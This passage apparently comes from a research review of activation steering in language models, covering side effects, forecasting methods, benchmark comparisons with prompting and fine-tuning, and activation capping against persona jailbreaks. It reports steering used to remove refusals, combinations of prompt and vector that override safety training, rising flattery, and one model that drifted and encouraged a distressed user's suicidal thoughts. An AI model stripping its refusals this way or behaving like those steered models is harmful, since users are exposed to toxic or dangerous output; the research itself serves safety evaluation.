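| Driving toward a solution in customer support | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Answering only what was asked | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Adding security defenses to code | Initiative | +0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for beginners | +0.89 |
| Explaining the rule behind a refusal | Punchy advertising copy | −0.89 |

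Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control experiment was small, but it suggests that the side effects come from the particular vectors and not from disturbing the activations in general.

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in the side effects of all three models. It ranges from short, punchy answers to elaborate ones in which the model takes initiative, gives examples and explains the background before the main idea. Many vectors with quite different names shift the model along this range, so a developer who wants more initiative will often get longer explanations as well.

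The researchers also estimated how many separate patterns the side effects contain. With σ as the size of each pattern, the estimate is

N = (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

The hundreds of side effects in each model reflect only a handful of patterns. On a measure that would give 1 for a single pattern and 10 for ten equally large ones, the result was 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 after the researchers shuffled the data.

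Ong and colleagues found that answer length explains at most 19% of the variation in side effects, so a judge that favors longer answers could not account for most of it. They also scored unsteered answers on the same 67 behaviors, and the largest pattern in those scores explained only about 9% or 10% of the variation. Steering must therefore produce most of the pattern in the side effects.

Safety behaviors fit the pattern less well. For four core safety behaviors, elaboration accounted for 41% to 43% of the side effects, measured by squared size, in the Gemma models and 60% in Qwen. Findings about safety in one model may not apply to another.

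The scoring is the weakest part of the experiment. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but this is only partly reassuring because two language models can make the same errors. The only human check on the judge's scores for the main behaviors came from one of the researchers, who rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviors, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. Agreement met the standard set in advance for only four behaviors: empathy, analogies, simplicity for beginners and the detection of harmful intent. It fell short for initiative and giving examples, which appear in most of the strongest effects. In these cases, there is good evidence that steering changes something the judge consistently detects, but weaker evidence that people would call it initiative.

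### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

Developers often try to predict side effects by comparing steering vectors. For example, if the vectors for humor and flattery have a cosine similarity close to 1, steering toward one should also produce the other. If this method were reliable, developers could predict side effects with a simple calculation instead of testing.

Side effects are often asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness, or covering everything relevant to the question, made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues do not explain this asymmetry. A possible reason is that a thorough answer about a medicine will probably mention what doctors don't know about it, whereas a model steered to disclose uncertainty may give a few hedged sentences and stop.

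Cosine similarity gives the same number whichever vector comes first:

cos(thoroughness, uncertainty) = cos(uncertainty, thoroughness)

Steering a model toward thoroughness makes it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Any symmetric measure of how the two behaviors are related gives the same number in both directions, so it can correctly predict at most one of these effects.

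Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The researchers retested these 187 pairs prompt by prompt. The opposite signs appeared again in all 39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 they could retest in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

A symmetric similarity measure must get one of the two directions wrong in each opposite-signed pair, so it could be right at most about 87% to 91% of the time across all the pairs linked both ways. Cosine similarity did far worse than that limit would suggest, explaining 6% of the variation in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best of several refinements reached 23%, but which one was best depended on the model, so a developer would have to measure the side effects first to know which to use.

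Li and colleagues used similarity to the refusal direction to explain changes in jailbreak success, but this similarity did not predict how steering changed refusals here either.

### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast of how steering one behavior changes another. It represents the steered behavior by how steering changes the activations, and the other behavior by what the activations look like when that behavior occurs. They derive both representations from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model, which the judge scores on all 67 behaviors.

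The researchers first train a linear probe for each behavior, which is a list of weights r that predicts the judge's score from the activations at a later layer. They then fit a matrix W that predicts the activations at that later layer from those at the layer where steering takes place, four or five layers earlier. The forecast for the effect of steering behavior i on behavior j is

forecast = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

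Two numbers are again enough for an invented example. Suppose the steering vectors for thoroughness and uncertainty are (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, which predicts no side effects either way. By the later layer, W has turned them into (2, 1) and (−1, 2). If the probe for thoroughness is (1, 0) and the probe for uncertainty is (0, 1), the forecasts are:

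- steering toward thoroughness changes uncertainty by (2, 1) · (0, 1) = +1
- steering toward uncertainty changes thoroughness by (−1, 2) · (1, 0) = −1

The method can therefore predict opposite signs. It also covers behaviors that a developer can't steer, since each of them needs only a probe.

To test the forecasts, Ong and colleagues held out one behavior at a time and used only side effects for which the probes worked well. For the 10% of pairs with the largest forecasts, they checked whether steering strengthened or weakened the behavior as predicted. The forecast direction was correct in 68% of cases in Gemma-3-4B, 78% in Gemma-3-12B and 71% in Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction would have been correct 50% to 58% of the time.

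These figures are less impressive next to cosine similarity's 66%, 75% and 67% on its own largest predictions, and the differences are small enough to be chance. The new method had a clearer advantage in ranking all the side effects of a new vector. Its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.35 to 0.39 on average, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Both methods fall far below the 0.83 to 0.91 that the researchers estimate a perfect forecast could reach, given the noise in their measurements.

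The forecasts are also poor at finding the largest side effects. A developer who tested only the top tenth of the forecasts would find 18% to 23% of them, about twice as many as with a random selection. When the method did catch a large effect, it got the direction right at least 90% of the time. The size of an effect depends mostly on which behavior is affected, because some behaviors shift easily under almost any steering. A list of these behaviors, taken from earlier measurements on the same model, was better at finding large effects than the forecasts were.

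A developer with one vector to release gains little from forecasting. Measuring that vector directly takes 1,920 answers, about as many as building the forecast, and the result is much more reliable. Forecasting saves work when there are many candidates. If a company had 30 possible vectors for a friendlier tone, measuring them all would take 57,600 answers. It could instead build the forecast once, drop the vectors that seem likely to weaken refusals or honesty, and measure the best three with 5,760 answers.

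The forecast can also help decide what to test first. If it predicts that a vector will weaken refusals, that is a good reason to start with a refusal test, but not enough to reject the vector, because roughly three in ten such predictions are wrong. A forecast of no effect does not justify skipping the test. The experiment also left out jailbreaks, where Goyal and Daumé found most of the damage from steering against over-refusal.

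### Side effects on honesty, morality and politics

Ong and colleagues used only one way of building vectors. Siu and colleagues compared five in *SteeringSafety*, which they first released in 2025 and revised for a conference in 2026. Three of the five (DIM, ACE and CAA) start from a difference between average activations, scaled to a direction d with a length of one. CAA adds this direction to the activations in the usual way, while DIM removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

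h′ = h − (h · d)d

Removing the part of an activation that lies along the direction (1, 0) turns (3, 1) into (0, 1). ACE replaces that part with the average amount found in examples without the behavior. If that average is 0.5, the result is (0.5, 1), which is closer to an activation the model would normally produce. The other two methods, PCA and LAT, find the direction along which the activations vary most. PCA compares all the examples at once, while LAT compares randomly chosen pairs.

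The benchmark covers nine areas with 18 datasets. Two of the areas are kinds of bias, and two are kinds of hallucination. Explicit bias means agreeing with toxic statements about a group, while implicit bias means relying on stereotypes to answer a question. Intrinsic hallucination means contradicting a text the user supplied, while extrinsic hallucination means inventing facts. The remaining areas are refusal, reasoning, social behaviors such as flattery, honesty about facts and opinions, and judgments about morality and politics. Siu and colleagues steered the models to show less of each kind of bias and hallucination, and to stop refusing harmful requests. An attacker would steer a model to stop refusing, so the side effects of doing so are weak evidence about steering with good intentions.

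Removing refusals also made the models flatter users more and do more to prolong conversations. Scores on simple moral dilemmas fell by up to 26%, but this depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse on these dilemmas and agreed with more toxic statements, while Qwen-2.5-7B hardly changed on either test.

Steering against hallucination also changed how often the models agreed with left-leaning statements, with shifts ranging from 25% to the right to 28% to the left. Steering the models to stick to the supplied text moved Gemma-2-2B left and Llama-3.1-8B right. It is unclear why this should affect a model's answers to political questions, and researchers would be unlikely to test for it without a broad benchmark.

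The side effects depended on the steering method as well as the target behavior. On Llama-3.1-8B, both CAA and PCA greatly reduced invented facts, but PCA also made the model contradict supplied texts less often, while CAA made it do so more often. This difference would not have shown up if the methods had been compared only on invented facts.

Developers can limit side effects by rejecting settings that disturb the model too much. Siu and colleagues normally discarded any combination of layer and steering strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering against refusals and hallucination worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled. The filter may help explain why reasoning held up well in these experiments, whereas clamping a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini ruined it.

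In a plain-language summary for the conference, Siu and colleagues wrote that there is "no clear pattern" in the spillover. Ong and colleagues did find a dominant pattern, but the two studies measured different things. *SteeringSafety* limits answers to 64 tokens and relies heavily on multiple-choice questions, so it could hardly detect a tendency to elaborate. When Ong and colleagues looked at safety, their results also differed between model families. Changes in answer length are probably a predictable side effect of steering, while changes in morals or politics are not, at least with current methods.

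Siu and colleagues hypothesize that steering one behavior changes others because the model's representations of concepts overlap, so pushing along one direction would also move others. Autoencoders are meant to separate these overlapping concepts. The overlaps would differ from model to model, which fits the results, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

### Whether concepts are directions that add and scale

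Most work on activation steering assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. This can be true even if the directions for different concepts overlap. In 2024 Chris Olah of Anthropic described two parts of the hypothesis. A model represents a combination of concepts by adding their directions, and a stronger presence of a concept by going further along the same direction.

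The forecasts of Ong and colleagues depend on both parts. Because W is a matrix, doubling a steering vector doubles every forecast, and the forecast for two vectors together is the sum of their separate forecasts:

W(v₁ + v₂) · r = (W v₁) · r + (W v₂) · r

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives counterexamples to both parts in ordinary language models. He used gradient descent to search for vectors with unusual properties. In one experiment, he found a single vector that steers for four tasks, including writing with negative sentiment. At each of four strengths, the model does a different task and not the other three. In another, he found two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

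A small calculation shows how a network can do this. Many networks contain units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, written φ(x) = max(0, x). Suppose a later layer combines three of them:

g(α) = φ(α) − 2φ(α − 1) + φ(α − 2)

At a strength of 1, g is 1, but at a strength of 3 it is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. If g switches on negative sentiment, the text is gloomy at a strength of 1 but not at 3, where another combination of units could respond instead. Adding two vectors can also trigger a response that neither triggers alone. For example, a unit that computes φ(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) outputs 0 when only one vector contributes 1, and 0.5 when both do.

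A critic could object that these vectors are artificial. A model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so a powerful search may well find a direction that normal text would never produce. If so, we would learn little from Hewitt's vectors about the concepts a model actually uses.

Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to consider the usual vectors more natural. An average of many activations is also odd, since it may not resemble any activation the model produces. He adds that vectors found by gradient descent steer better than averages without reducing the quality of the text. He argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition rules out his examples, though he accepts that such a definition may exist.

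Hewitt's reply is strong as a warning to developers. Some already use vectors trained to make the desired answers more likely, as do two of the five methods that Goyal and Daumé tested, so developers can't assume their vectors are natural. The reply is weaker as an argument about how models usually work, because Hewitt searched for vectors that break the rules, and finding some does not show how common they are. He concedes that some directions may be truly linear and that adding vectors often steers models well.

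The evidence from ordinary vectors is mixed. When Ong and colleagues checked how well straight lines fit their scores, they detected curvature in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The curvature was slight, so scaling works fairly well for averaged vectors at moderate strengths. But Ronge and colleagues' tennis feature produced the wrong sport at low strength, even though it did not come from a search for odd behavior.

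Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested the hypothesis in another way. If a steering vector contains the concept it is named after, a sparse autoencoder should be able to break the vector down and find the matching feature. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. Steering vectors may work through something other than the concepts they are named after, or the autoencoder's features may be a poor list of the model's concepts, as the trouble with their labels suggests. Either way, the result counts against using features to explain steering vectors.

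In 2024, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reported that steering often made models significantly worse, and recommended measuring the damage and exploring nonlinear methods.

The dispute affects how developers should test. If concepts always added and scaled, a developer could test two vectors separately, each at one strength, and calculate their effects at other strengths or in combination. Hewitt's examples show that such calculations can fail completely. In his second experiment, if neither vector alone has any effect on the third task, a linear forecast for their sum is zero, yet the sum steers the model to do that task. Xiong and colleagues' advice to retest after any change of vector or strength should therefore also cover combinations of vectors.

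## Activation steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Whether to use a steering vector depends on the alternatives as well as its side effects, because prompting or fine-tuning might have the same effect with less damage. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues compared these options with SteerScope, a set of tests covering 23 methods. They steered two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, toward 500 concepts. No activation method achieved a stronger target effect than prompting without larger combined side effects.

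### How SteerScope scores a method

The concepts come from the labels of sparse autoencoder features and cover ordinary text, code and mathematics. A steered model has to work the concept into its answers, even to unrelated requests. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without, and most of the methods used these pairs as training data.

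Nineteen of the methods change activations, two use prompting, and two use fine-tuning. In the main prompting method, a language model writes a short instruction for each concept. The simpler prompting method always uses the same sentence, telling the model to bring in the concept even if the answer makes no sense.

SteerScope has 15 measures. One is the target effect, the judge model's concept score from 0 to 2. Eleven cover side effects: relevance to the request, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following exact instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, attack success and over-refusal. The last three cover how well a method works in other languages and how much it depends on its training examples.

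The side-effect measures use different scales, so Yang and colleagues divide each change by the range of its scale:

damage = (unsteered score − steered score) / range

The combined score is the average damage across eleven measures. Damage is the fall in a score divided by the measure's range, or the rise where a lower score is better. If relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale, the damage is 0.4/2 = 0.2. If accuracy on a knowledge test falls from 60% to 55%, the damage is 0.05. A combined score of 0.10 means the measures got worse by an average of 10% of their ranges.

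### Comparing methods across a range of strengths

Most of the activation methods have an adjustable strength, and Yang and colleagues tried up to 14 values for each. These values are not comparable between methods, since strengths ranged from 0.2 to 5 for many methods but from 5 to 500 for one. Comparing methods at one setting each can mislead, even if each setting is sensible. Suppose method A gains 0.5 points of target effect with combined side effects of 0.04, and method B gains 1.0 with combined side effects of 0.08. Method A looks gentler, but if raising its strength until it also gains 1.0 increases its side effects to 0.15, B is the better choice for anyone who needs that much effect.

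SteerScope plots target effect against side effects at each steering strength. The curves generally rise, so a stronger target effect usually comes with more damage. Some weak settings improved scores on unrelated tests. On the smaller model's knowledge test, some of these gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the steering direction, so those gains probably came from the particular concept rather than from any small disturbance to the model.

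For the tests of languages and training data, Yang and colleagues needed one strength per method. They chose the one with the highest harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency. Suppose a low strength produces four answers that each score 1 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency. A high strength produces two perfect answers and two fluent ones that express the concept but ignore the question, scoring 2, 0 and 2. The ordinary average is 1.67 at both strengths. The harmonic mean separates them:

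- low strength: 3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5 for every answer
- high strength: (2 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1.0

The rule therefore picks the low strength. Yang and colleagues chose the strengths on the same English prompts they used to measure the target effect. This gives the adjustable methods a slight advantage, because a prompt has only one setting.

### The strongest method and its cost

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) introduced A-PSR, which raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, very large effects on a two-point scale. Its combined side effects were 0.11 and 0.12. Prompting expressed the concepts less strongly but had smaller side effects, so a developer who needs the strongest possible effect may still have reason to choose A-PSR.

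Heyman and Vandeputte designed A-PSR to imitate prompting. They treat a prompt as a kind of activation steering, since it also changes what the model computes. To measure the change, they run the same answer through the model with and without the prompt:

Δ = activation with the prompt − activation without it

They then train small additions at every layer to reproduce Δ without the prompt. In a small Llama model steered toward flattery, A-PSR matched the original prompt's activations from layer 10 onward more closely than a differently worded prompt asking for the same trait did.

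An ordinary steering vector changes every token by the same amount, whereas a prompt changes some tokens a lot and barely affects others. This may be one reason the simplest vectors perform badly. In SteerScope, methods that only average or compare activations generally had worse trade-offs than methods that train the intervention.

### A prompt and a vector in five languages

Yang and colleagues also gave the steered models the same requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, with points on a two-point scale:

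| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

In English, the prompt lowered relevance by about 0.12 points for each point gained in concept expression. The difference-of-means vector lowered it by 0.84, about seven times as much. In the other languages, the model steered with the vector expressed the concept just as strongly but lost almost two points of relevance for each point gained. If a developer steers a model toward baseball and someone asks in Spanish for a soup recipe, the model is as likely to mention baseball as it would be in English but less likely to explain the soup.

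Of the 13 methods with a worthwhile effect on this model, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, so a developer who tested only in English would miss the additional loss. The prompt was one of the 11, but its loss remained small.

The vector worked better on the larger model. In English, it raised the score by 0.46 points and reduced relevance by 0.38, while the prompt raised the score by 1.08 and reduced relevance by only 0.04.

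On the smaller model, fine-tuning with LoRA had a slightly stronger effect than the prompt but reduced relevance nearly three times as much. On the larger model, its effect was weaker than the prompt's, and it still reduced relevance more. But LoRA learned each concept from only 72 positive examples, and Yang and colleagues had the resources to run full fine-tuning for only 20 concepts. These results are therefore weak evidence about the far larger training runs that companies use to change a chatbot's behavior.

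### What earlier benchmarks found

SteerScope borrows much of its design from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested the same two models on 500 concepts and ranked methods by the same harmonic mean. In *AxBench*, prompting averaged 0.89 out of 2, LoRA 0.62, difference of means 0.24 and autoencoder features 0.17. Prompting scored 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while difference of means scored 0.24 on both.

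Prompting offers the best balance in both benchmarks, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they share models, judge prompts and a judge model. SteerScope's main contribution is its wider range of side effects, which changes the assessment of A-PSR. On AxBench's score alone, activation steering would appear to have overtaken prompting, since A-PSR scored 0.87 against prompting's 0.73 on the smaller model and 1.12 against 1.08 on the larger one.

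Autoencoder features may be better for steering than AxBench found. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had put on their own posts, and chose a separate strength for each feature. The features then performed almost as well as LoRA, though still worse than prompting. This supports the view that poor labels caused much of the features' weak performance in AxBench.

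Jørgensen and Hansen add that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers have trained these models to follow instructions. The objection is good when judging how well a method finds concepts inside a model. For a developer choosing between methods, however, that training is an advantage of prompting, and Jørgensen and Hansen accept that the result matters for most practical uses.

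### Using a prompt and a vector together

The best evidence for combining the two comes from *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026). The researchers steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as they summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. The difference-of-means vectors targeted topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity.

Another study found, unlike Wu and colleagues, that steering vectors usually gave stronger control than prompts in small models and about equal control in large ones. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, a prompt asking for optimism raised the average sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. A vector at strength 2 raised it to 0.79.

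The difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Every sentence of a summary can express sentiment, while many AxBench concepts are specific and have to fit into an unrelated answer. Braun and colleagues also measured control separately from quality, whereas AxBench's score penalizes an off-topic answer even if the concept is clear. The two studies agree on quality. Strong steering harmed the summaries, while prompting barely did. The steered models first invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that were not in the article, and at higher strengths they repeated the same words.

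Braun and colleagues found that combining a steering vector with a prompt reduced the steering strength needed. In Gemma-3-12B, the combination moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction at a strength of 0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5. They considered the combination the best trade-off at moderate strengths, but at high strengths it also increased the damage.

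Combining steering with prompting also created a safety risk. Steering alone produced toxic summaries only at strengths that also severely degraded the text. With a matching prompt, Llama-3B's summaries became much more toxic at moderate strengths, without the text breaking down completely. A developer who combines the two methods for better control may therefore also override the model's safety training more effectively.

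Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, had less encouraging results with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. A user describes a style, such as "be funny", and the tool picks autoencoder features and strengths for it. Sprejer and colleagues tried 14 styles on two Llama models while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. A judge scored the style on a scale up to 5:

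| Method | Style, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Style, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 79.0% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting gives the best balance. Their numbers support this, but on the larger model the prompt hardly changed the style, so it could do little harm. They also counted an answer as wrong if the model left out the required answer tag, so part of the lost accuracy may come from missing tags. Even so, a 20-point fall is too large to ignore in a product that answers factual questions.

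Combining prompting with Auto Steer was more accurate than Auto Steer alone but less accurate than prompting alone. This doesn't rule out the moderate combinations that Braun and colleagues recommend, because Auto Steer set the steering strength automatically and the researchers did not test weaker settings. SteerScope doesn't answer the question either, because it tested prompts and vectors only separately.

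Steering can also make a model more likely to follow an instruction already in its prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte gave four models formatting instructions, then added steering vectors trained on successful answers. Mistral-7B followed 61.8% of the instructions with the prompt alone and 85.5% with a vector added, but its coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100. For Gemma-2-9B, compliance rose from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. The vector can't replace the prompt, because some instructions contain details that the vector doesn't specify, such as whether to divide an answer into two sections or three.

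### How far the SteerScope result reaches

Both Gemma models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots. Braun and colleagues found that larger models tolerate steering better but that prompting benefits even more from size, so there is no particular reason to expect the ranking to reverse at larger scales.

The choice of layer put some methods at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20, about halfway through the larger model but more than three quarters of the way through the smaller one. In AxBench, difference of means scored 0.30 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.18 at layer 20. A better layer would therefore have helped, but prompting scored about 0.7 in both comparisons.

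The judge is another weak point. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score concept, relevance and fluency, and relied on a human check from AxBench in which five people each rated 30 answers. The judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 correlation between people, so the judge was about as reliable as another person, though people did not agree very closely. Averaging thousands of answers removes much of the random error but not a consistent bias, such as scoring answers higher when they name the concept. Seven of the eleven side-effect measures are scored with answer keys or fixed rules, so errors in the judge's scores can't explain the whole result.

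Equal weighting is harder to defend, because it can hide a serious harm. Suppose a vector raised a model's attack success rate by 55 percentage points and changed nothing else. Most developers would refuse to release such a model, yet the vector's combined score would be only 0.55/11 = 0.05, less than half of A-PSR's.

Yang and colleagues tested how much the weights given to each measure matter by drawing a million random sets of them and checking how often another setting had both a stronger target effect and smaller side effects than the prompt. When all sets of weights were equally likely, the prompt remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of draws for each model. When a few measures carried most of the weight, this fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. The general result is therefore robust, but someone who cares almost entirely about one kind of harm is better served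 by looking at that measure alone. For example, the methods' ranking on needless refusals had little in common with their ranking on most other measures.

The wording of the prompt also matters, and a careless prompt can do worse than careful steering. On the larger model, the simple fixed sentence raised the concept score by 1.45 points in English, more than A-PSR did, but it lowered relevance by 0.51 points, compared with only 0.04 for the prompt written for each concept.

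SteerScope's eleven measures would also mostly miss the changes in initiative and explanation that Ong and colleagues found among 67 behaviors, whether a prompt or a steering vector caused them.

### Where activation steering has an advantage

A vector's strength is a number, so a developer can try settings between "off" and "full" without rewriting anything. In the Llama model whose news summaries Braun and colleagues steered, sentiment moved as follows:

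| Strength | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

Going from 1 to 2 adds twice as much as going from 0 to 1, but the developer can measure the curve once and choose a point on it. Braun and colleagues tried only three kinds of prompt, which discouraged the trait, encouraged it or left it alone. A prompt could also ask for slightly more optimism, but Chang and colleagues' rewriting experiments suggest that models often misjudge how large a change they are being asked for.

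Activation steering may work better for personality traits than for topics. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models toward malice, flattery and made-up facts, adjusting the strength until the text was as coherent as with a prompt. At that level of coherence, all three models expressed the traits more strongly with A-PSR than with a prompt. The margin was about one point out of 100 in the two Llama models and 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B. They didn't test whether A-PSR harmed the models' knowledge or safety in this experiment, so it could have had the same hidden side effects as in SteerScope.

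*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) rates steering, prompting and fine-tuning on eight criteria, including reliability, specificity, the amount of data needed and how easily a developer can undo the change. Prompting needs no training but can be sensitive to phrasing and the order of examples. Full fine-tuning is reliable but expensive and difficult to reverse, whereas a developer can switch activation steering off at any time.

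They also rate steering as more specific than prompting, meaning that it causes fewer unwanted changes. This rating summarizes separate studies, and SteerScope's direct comparison suggests the opposite, most clearly for difference-of-means vectors. Steering's data advantage is also smaller than it seems. Simple vectors keep much of their effect when built from a handful of examples, but that effect is small even with more examples. A-PSR has a much stronger effect but needs more examples to reach it in full.

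### Why products rarely offer it

Goedecke argued in May 2026 that prompting works better than activation steering for most of steering's uses. A prompt also changes the activations, and ordinary language allows much finer distinctions than the sliders that steering could give users for traits such as brevity. His other reasons are that the laboratories prefer training and that API customers can't access the activations.

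Goedecke considers whether steering might provide what prompts can't, either a quality nobody can ask for, such as greater intelligence, or knowledge that takes too many words to express, such as familiarity with a large codebase. He doubts that either would work, because finding a vector that held so much would amount to training a better model.

Goedecke was writing about DwarfStar 4, a new program for running the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one's own computer. It has steering built in, but its first example adjusted how wordy the model was, which a prompt can also do. He thought that if he was wrong, practical uses should appear within six months. SteerScope came out within that time and mostly supports him. The formatting experiment is a partial exception, because the users had already asked for what they wanted and the steering vector made the models more likely to comply.

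## Steering only when it is needed

An ordinary steering vector acts on every token, so a vector meant to reduce flattery also changes the activations while the model does long division. Some researchers have therefore tried steering only when the assistant's character starts to drift, hoping to keep it stable without making the model less capable.

### Persona vectors and preventative steering

In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a developer only has to describe the trait in ordinary language. An automatic procedure then collects the examples, builds difference-of-means vectors from them and keeps the vector from the layer where steering works best.

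Steering can reduce flattery that a model has picked up in fine-tuning. Anthropic's researchers found that subtracting the flattery vector while the model runs does this but also lowers MMLU scores. Such losses can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding an honesty vector to every token lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by about 13 points.

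Preventative steering does the reverse, adding the flattery vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterward. Suppose the training examples are so flattering that the model has to move 3 units along the flattery direction to reproduce them. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights change until they supply all 3 units. If the vector supplies them instead, fine-tuning puts little pressure on the weights to change in that direction, and once the vector is removed, the model is about as flattering as it was before fine-tuning. Inoculation prompting relies on much the same idea but uses a sentence instead of a vector.

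This reduced general knowledge less than steering after training does, probably because nothing is added to the finished model's activations when it runs. A developer who steers after training has to subtract the 3 units from the activations at every token, including those in a chemistry answer.

Preventative steering works only for traits the developer expects the model to learn from the data. It could have side effects. If the flattery vector also makes answers longer, training may adjust the weights to offset the extra length, and the model would then write shorter answers once the developer removes the vector.

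### Activation capping

A model's character can also change during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. For each model, they averaged the activations for the roles it fully adopted and subtracted the result from the average when it answered as itself. The difference is the Assistant Axis, which measures how closely the model keeps to its usual character.

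In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the Assistant end while they helped with code or writing. They drifted away from it in discussions of their own nature and in conversations that resembled therapy. In one of these, Llama-3.3-70B eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, leaves an activation h alone unless it falls below a threshold τ along the axis. With v as the axis, scaled to a length of one, the steered activation is

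h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose the steering axis is v = (1, 0) and the threshold is τ = 3. The activation (5, 2) has a value of 5 along the axis, which is 2 above the threshold. The minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so capping leaves it unchanged. The activation (1, 2) is 2 below the threshold, so capping raises it to (3, 2). Constant steering by 2 units would also raise (1, 2) to (3, 2), but it would push (5, 2) to (7, 2) even though that activation needed no correction.

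The researchers set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of a large sample of the model's own answers, some in its usual character and some in other roles. The average Assistant answer lies at roughly the same value, so capping probably adjusts quite a few ordinary answers slightly.

The test of capping used 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to play a character likely to cooperate with harmful requests. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The best settings for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores in instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

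This is a much better trade-off than most of the constant methods achieved, but a 60% reduction still leaves many harmful answers. A model that complied 80% of the time would still comply 32% of the time. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the trade-off may be slightly worse on others. Some of them work at Anthropic, but they used open-weight models, as nearly all research on selective steering does, so the results may not carry over to a model like Claude.

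The ability tests also don't cover fiction, where capping seems most likely to interfere. Requests for a particular literary voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant end of the axis. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from that end, though the demon gave more harmful answers. A threshold on this axis can't separate the two roles, so a novelist who asks for an angel's monologue may get one that sounds more like a consultant.

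### A threshold calibrated in English

Lu and colleagues calibrated their threshold in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the extraction in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B and checked where the model's ordinary answers lay relative to the English threshold. On average, only the English answers were above it. Languages with less text on the web tended to be furthest below.

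If ordinary Swahili answers have a value of 1 along the axis and the threshold is 3, capping adds about 2 units even when someone asks for a soup recipe. For that user, capping is nearly the same as constant steering. The added steering might make the model safer, since jailbreaks work better in languages with little training data, but it could also reduce the model's ability, which capping was meant to avoid. It is unclear which effect would be larger, because Yoo and colleagues measured the answers' positions along the axis but not their quality after capping.

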